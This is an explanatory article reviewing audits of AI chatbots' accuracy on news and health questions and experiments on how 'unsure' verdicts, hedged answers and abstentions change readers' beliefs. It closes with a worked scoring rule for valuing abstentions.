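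How much context an answer needs is a matter of judgement. A Spanish journalist criticised Gemini for reporting an early estimate that an earthquake's death toll could exceed 10,000 without giving the underlying forecast, a 35% probability of between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths. A person who only wanted the confirmed toll might find that detail distracting. Professional fact-checkers agree less about degrees of truth than about outright falsehoods, so judgements about missing context are likely to vary too.

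The organisers tried to make the grading consistent by giving the 271 journalists written and video instructions, with examples of "some" and "significant" issues. They also had a central team check the data. But their methodology gives no measure of how often two journalists would agree if they graded the same answer independently, so a difference of a few points between countries or assistants could come from differences in how the journalists graded.

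### What the auditors actually tested

Companies often object that auditors tested something other than the product people use. Auditors who send many questions tend to use an application programming interface (API), which lets their software query the chatbot directly, instead of the public app. Claude and Copilot produced three-quarters of the clear errors in the IFPG audit, and a spokesperson for Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's key safeguards might have been inactive through the API. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found similar results.

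Full Fact faced the same objection over an earlier trial. From February 2026, its reporters asked Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT about claims shortly before publishing fact-checks of those claims, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. Google complained that the trial used outdated models through a developer channel, and said the public Gemini site consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them.

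Google's retest is weak evidence about what users saw earlier, because Full Fact had published its fact-checks by then. Several models in the trial gave corrected answers after publication, often citing those articles. The trial also doesn't show how often the models made errors, because Full Fact reported 39 errors without giving the total number of answers.

Labelling each answer "debunk" or "repeat" would also have missed some of those errors. One Gemini model correctly said there were no reports of Prince William challenging London's mayor over the city's priorities, but then added false claims about King Charles. A grader who checked only the original rumour would count that answer as a success.

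The choice of questions affects the results as much as the coding does. Tiller and colleagues describe their prompts as "adversarial-like", and NewsGuard selects false claims. Such tests are good at finding weaknesses, but their error rates don't apply to ordinary requests. The EBU avoided trick questions, but the share of responses with a significant issue other than sourcing still ranged from 9% for the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup to 48% for whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. A different set of 30 questions could have changed the headline figure considerably.

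The two approaches can suggest opposite trends. In the BBC's own results, the share of responses with significant issues fell from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37% in the second. NewsGuard's August audits showed false claims nearly doubling over a partly overlapping period. Both results can be right, because a chatbot may get better at explaining the news while web search makes it more vulnerable to new propaganda.

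The EBU study used realistic questions, but its test conditions differed from ordinary use. The broadcasters asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' reporting where possible, and those that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the test. Ordinary users may therefore get answers from weaker sources.

The products also change faster than researchers publish. ChatGPT's free version used GPT-4o when the broadcasters tested it and a version of GPT-5 by the time their study appeared. Tiller and colleagues published their health results 14 months after collecting the responses. Those figures are still a useful record of what people were told in early 2025, but a poor guide to the same chatbots today.

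Researchers can get larger samples by generating questions automatically. The Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, created more than 22,000 question-and-answer pairs from the government's website and used them to test 11 models. It measured factuality, abstention and length separately. Questions generated this way are less realistic, because people rarely phrase a question as neatly as the page that contains the answer.

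## Experiments with readers: what an "unsure" verdict does

Most scoring rules give an abstention zero points, as if reading "I'm not sure whether this is true" had no effect on what people believe. Researchers can test this assumption by showing AI verdicts to only some participants, then comparing the beliefs of the two groups.

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 2,159 Americans each saw 40 real political headlines, half true and half false. About half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the others said whether they would share it. In both groups, some saw only the headlines, some also saw ChatGPT's assessment of each one, some could click to see that assessment, and some saw a fact-check written by a person.

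The assessments came from GPT-3.5, an old model, without web search. The researchers asked it whether each headline was likely to be true and sorted its replies into three categories:

| Headlines | Judged true | Judged false | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| 20 false | 0 | 18 | 2 |

*Beyond AI advice*, a later reanalysis of the data, counts "unsure" as incorrect, which makes ChatGPT about 52% accurate. Its selective accuracy was 84% and its net score was 42.5%, so by either of these measures it looks like a fairly useful fact-checker.

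ChatGPT's assessments didn't help the participants, though. DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. It was 4.5 points lower among people who had to see ChatGPT's assessments than among those who saw only headlines, but the difference was not statistically significant. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18.1 points. However, they always opened with a clear verdict and commented on the publisher's reliability, and the researchers tested them a year later. Their advantage may come from being definite and correct rather than from being written by humans.

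The effect of ChatGPT's assessments depended on the verdict. The table gives the significant changes, in percentage points, compared with people who saw only the headlines:

| Headline and verdict | Number of headlines | Belief | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, judged true | 3 | No significant change | +11.1 |
| True, judged false | 4 | −12.8 | No significant change |
| True, unsure | 13 | No significant change | No significant change |
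| False, judged false | 18 | No significant change | No significant change |
| False, unsure | 2 | +9.1 | +9.8 |

A score of zero for "unsure" seems about right for the 13 true headlines. But on the two false ones, an "unsure" verdict did about 70% as much harm to the accuracy of readers' beliefs as a wrong verdict did on true headlines. Two headlines are a weak basis for a general rule, and this part of the analysis was exploratory. The wording may also have mattered. ChatGPT's uncertain replies often began with "It is possible that", which someone who would otherwise have dismissed a headline could take as mild support.

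When ChatGPT correctly judged a headline false, people who chose to see its assessment were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than people who chose not to. They may have opened the assessments mainly for headlines they already believed and then ignored the verdict, so this difference doesn't show that the assessments misled them.

### A newer model with web search

PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds* quotes DeVerna's warning that the ChatGPT version was outdated and that other models or live conversations might give different results. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested both. Its 705 American participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with a chatbot and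 rated it again. The chatbot used GPT-5.1 with web search and opened each assessment with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable".

The researchers had set up a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of the chatbot. In one experiment, participants used both versions, and in the other, they chose one. These are the average changes in trust:

| Verdict | True headlines, both chatbots | True headlines, chosen chatbot | False headlines, both chatbots | False headlines, chosen chatbot |
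|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.93 | +1.09 | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| Wrong | −0.96 | −1.02 | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 | −0.49 | −0.66 |

When participants used both chatbots, a verdict of "unverifiable" lowered trust in a headline roughly two-thirds as much as "false" did, which was useful when the headline was false and harmful when it was true. When participants chose their chatbot, "unverifiable" still lowered trust in false headlines but slightly raised trust in true ones.

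The results for "unverifiable" verdicts are less certain than the others. Both chatbots labelled at least 80% of the headlines correctly, so there were few "unverifiable" verdicts to study, and some of the changes were not significant. Nobody rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so part of any change could come from rating them again.

For false headlines, this is the opposite of what DeVerna et al. found. He et al. suggest three reasons for the difference: DeVerna et al. used an older ChatGPT with no web search or special setup for fact-checking, their headlines varied more in age, and their participants saw screenshots instead of having a conversation. Wording may also explain it, because "Unverifiable" sounds like a warning and "It is possible that" does not. Neither study tested the two wordings on the same headlines.

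### Hedged answers can make readers more accurate

A system can also give an answer while expressing doubt. Graders often ignore such hedges, though readers take them into account. In *I'm Not Sure, But...*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 American crowd workers eight yes/no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. One group had no AI system, and the others saw replies based on Microsoft's Copilot, four of them right and four wrong.

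In two of the groups with AI, half of the replies, chosen at random, opened with a hedge. It was either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The results for whole groups, including the replies without hedges, were:

| Measure | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader gave the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
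| Reader's answer was correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

All four differences between first-person hedges and no hedges were significant, while impersonal hedges had weaker, non-significant effects. People without AI were the most accurate, but the researchers had deliberately made the AI system wrong half the time.

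First-person hedges seem to have made readers warier of the whole system. People in the group shown these hedges answered 73.6% of the questions correctly when the reply had no hedge and 75.7% when it had one, compared with 63.9% for people who never saw a hedge. They were also less willing to use the system.

Whether an individual hedge helps depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong. A first-person hedge lowered readers' accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. If the AI has a probability p of being right, the hedge therefore helps on average when

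8.4(1 − p) > 3.0p,

or when p is below about 74%. For impersonal hedges, which cost 11.7 points and gained 15.2, the limit is about 57%. These thresholds are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis, but they suggest that an accurate system would do harm by hedging everything.

Small differences in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 4% of people relied on an answer introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be only four people.

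Participants in the medical experiment were much less put off by "I'm not sure". They still gave the AI's answer about 73% of the time after a first-person hedge. The tasks were different, but the detailed explanation and links after each hedge probably reassured them.

### Readers prefer a wrong answer to none

An abstention also affects what people think of the system. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people rate 18 replies each to questions from TruthfulQA. Some replies were correct and some contained invented facts. Depending on the group, the system also declined to answer, either rarely or often. The paper calls these replies refusals, but they are closer to abstentions because the reason, when one was given, was missing or conflicting information.

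Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false ones, and least with abstentions, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks abstentions above false answers. A developer who trained a model on satisfaction ratings like these could therefore teach it to guess, even if every benchmark penalised errors. However, nothing depended on the answers in this experiment, and a person who had acted on a false answer would probably be less satisfied with it.

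Nahar and colleagues found that people rated the answers of a system that sometimes abstained no more accurate than those of a system that always answered, so abstaining did not make its answers more credible. Giving a reason made occasional abstentions more acceptable but didn't help when they were frequent.

### Truth scales and partial corrections

A "Half True" verdict is also not a plain yes or no, and researchers have tested how readers respond to graded verdicts like this. The experiments used fact-checks done by people, so the results may not apply to AI.

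In *Correcting Political and Consumer Misperceptions* (2018), Amazeen, Thorson and colleagues compared corrections that included a visual "truth scale" with corrections that only explained the context. The scale made corrections of non-political claims more effective but had no effect on corrections of political ones. Readers generally preferred the versions with scales. The study found no increase in backlash, though some journalists had feared that a blunt rating would provoke partisan readers.

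Walter and colleagues' meta-analysis, *Fact-Checking* (2020), is less favourable to scales. It combined 30 results on political misinformation, covering 20,963 people, and found that fact-checks improved beliefs by an average of 0.29 standard deviations (d = 0.29), a modest effect. The effect was weaker when fact-checks used truth scales, refuted only part of a claim or dealt with campaign statements.

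The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the meta-analysis covers only political claims, and the 2018 experiment found no benefit for those. The meta-analysis also compares different studies, and the ones that used scales may have tested harder claims. The experiment varied the scale itself, so it is better evidence of what a scale does, though only for the claims it tested.

Readers should change their minds less about a half-true claim than about an outright falsehood, so the weaker effect of partial refutations isn't necessarily a failure. If an experiment measured only how far belief falls, a "half true" verdict would score lower than a "false" one even when "half true" was more accurate.

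### Do readers go on to check?

An "unsure" verdict could be valuable if it sends people to a better source. DeVerna and colleagues didn't measure whether it does, and He and colleagues recorded only changes in trust after the conversation with the chatbot. The medical experiment by Kim and colleagues comes closest to measuring this. People reported doing their own web search for 34.1% of answers after a reply with a first-person hedge, compared with 23.0% after an unhedged reply. Clicks on the links in the replies did not change significantly.

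People probably overstate how often they check sources. In the same experiment, participants said they had used the linked sources for 64% to 72% of their answers, depending on the group, but clicked on a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading the titles of the links as using them.

Surveys of chatbot users have the same weakness. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 94.7% of respondents said they checked answers some of the time, while 39 people said they never did and 14 said they always did. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) asked 199 people how they had decided whether to trust a chatbot: 33 always checked, 115 checked under certain conditions and 51 didn't mention checking. Most said intuition gave them a reason to check, for example when an answer sounded wrong. An answer of "I'm not sure" gives readers a warning that a plausible falsehood does not.

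The experiments on headlines and medical questions were also all limited to American participants, a single online session and material that the researchers had chosen. A 20-minute survey can't show whether somebody who sees "unverifiable" every day would learn to check such claims or to ignore the label.

### What an abstention is worth

The value of an abstention to a reader depends on what the reader believed beforehand. Suppose an "unsure" verdict draws people ten percentage points towards the middle. The Brier loss, the squared distance between belief and truth, then changes as follows:

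| Claim | Belief before | Belief after | Loss before | Loss after | Value to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 60% | 50% | 0.36 | 0.25 | +0.11 |
| False | 30% | 40% | 0.09 | 0.16 | −0.07 |
| True | 60% | 50% | 0.16 | 0.25 | −0.09 |
| True | 30% | 40% | 0.49 | 0.36 | +0.13 |

An "unsure" verdict helps readers who were leaning the wrong way and harms those who were leaning the right way. If it changes nobody's mind and nobody checks the claim, its value is zero, as most scoring rules assume.

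An "unsure" verdict can have positive value even if it persuades nobody, because it can prompt readers to check the claim. Suppose readers are 60% sure of a false claim, and the verdict leads 30% of them to look it up and learn the truth. Their average squared error falls from 0.36 to about 0.25, though the readers who check spend time doing so.

A test designer could include this value in the scoring rule. If an abstention is worth v points instead of zero and the error penalty is L, answering is better when

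p > (L + v)/(1 + L).

With L = 1, the confidence threshold rises from 50% to 70% if v = 0.4, as in the I-CALM experiment, and falls to 25% if v = −0.5. A positive v would suit a newsroom tool whose users investigate every unresolved claim. Zero or a negative v could be more realistic for a label under a social media post, where few people may look further. None of these experiments measured v in either setting.
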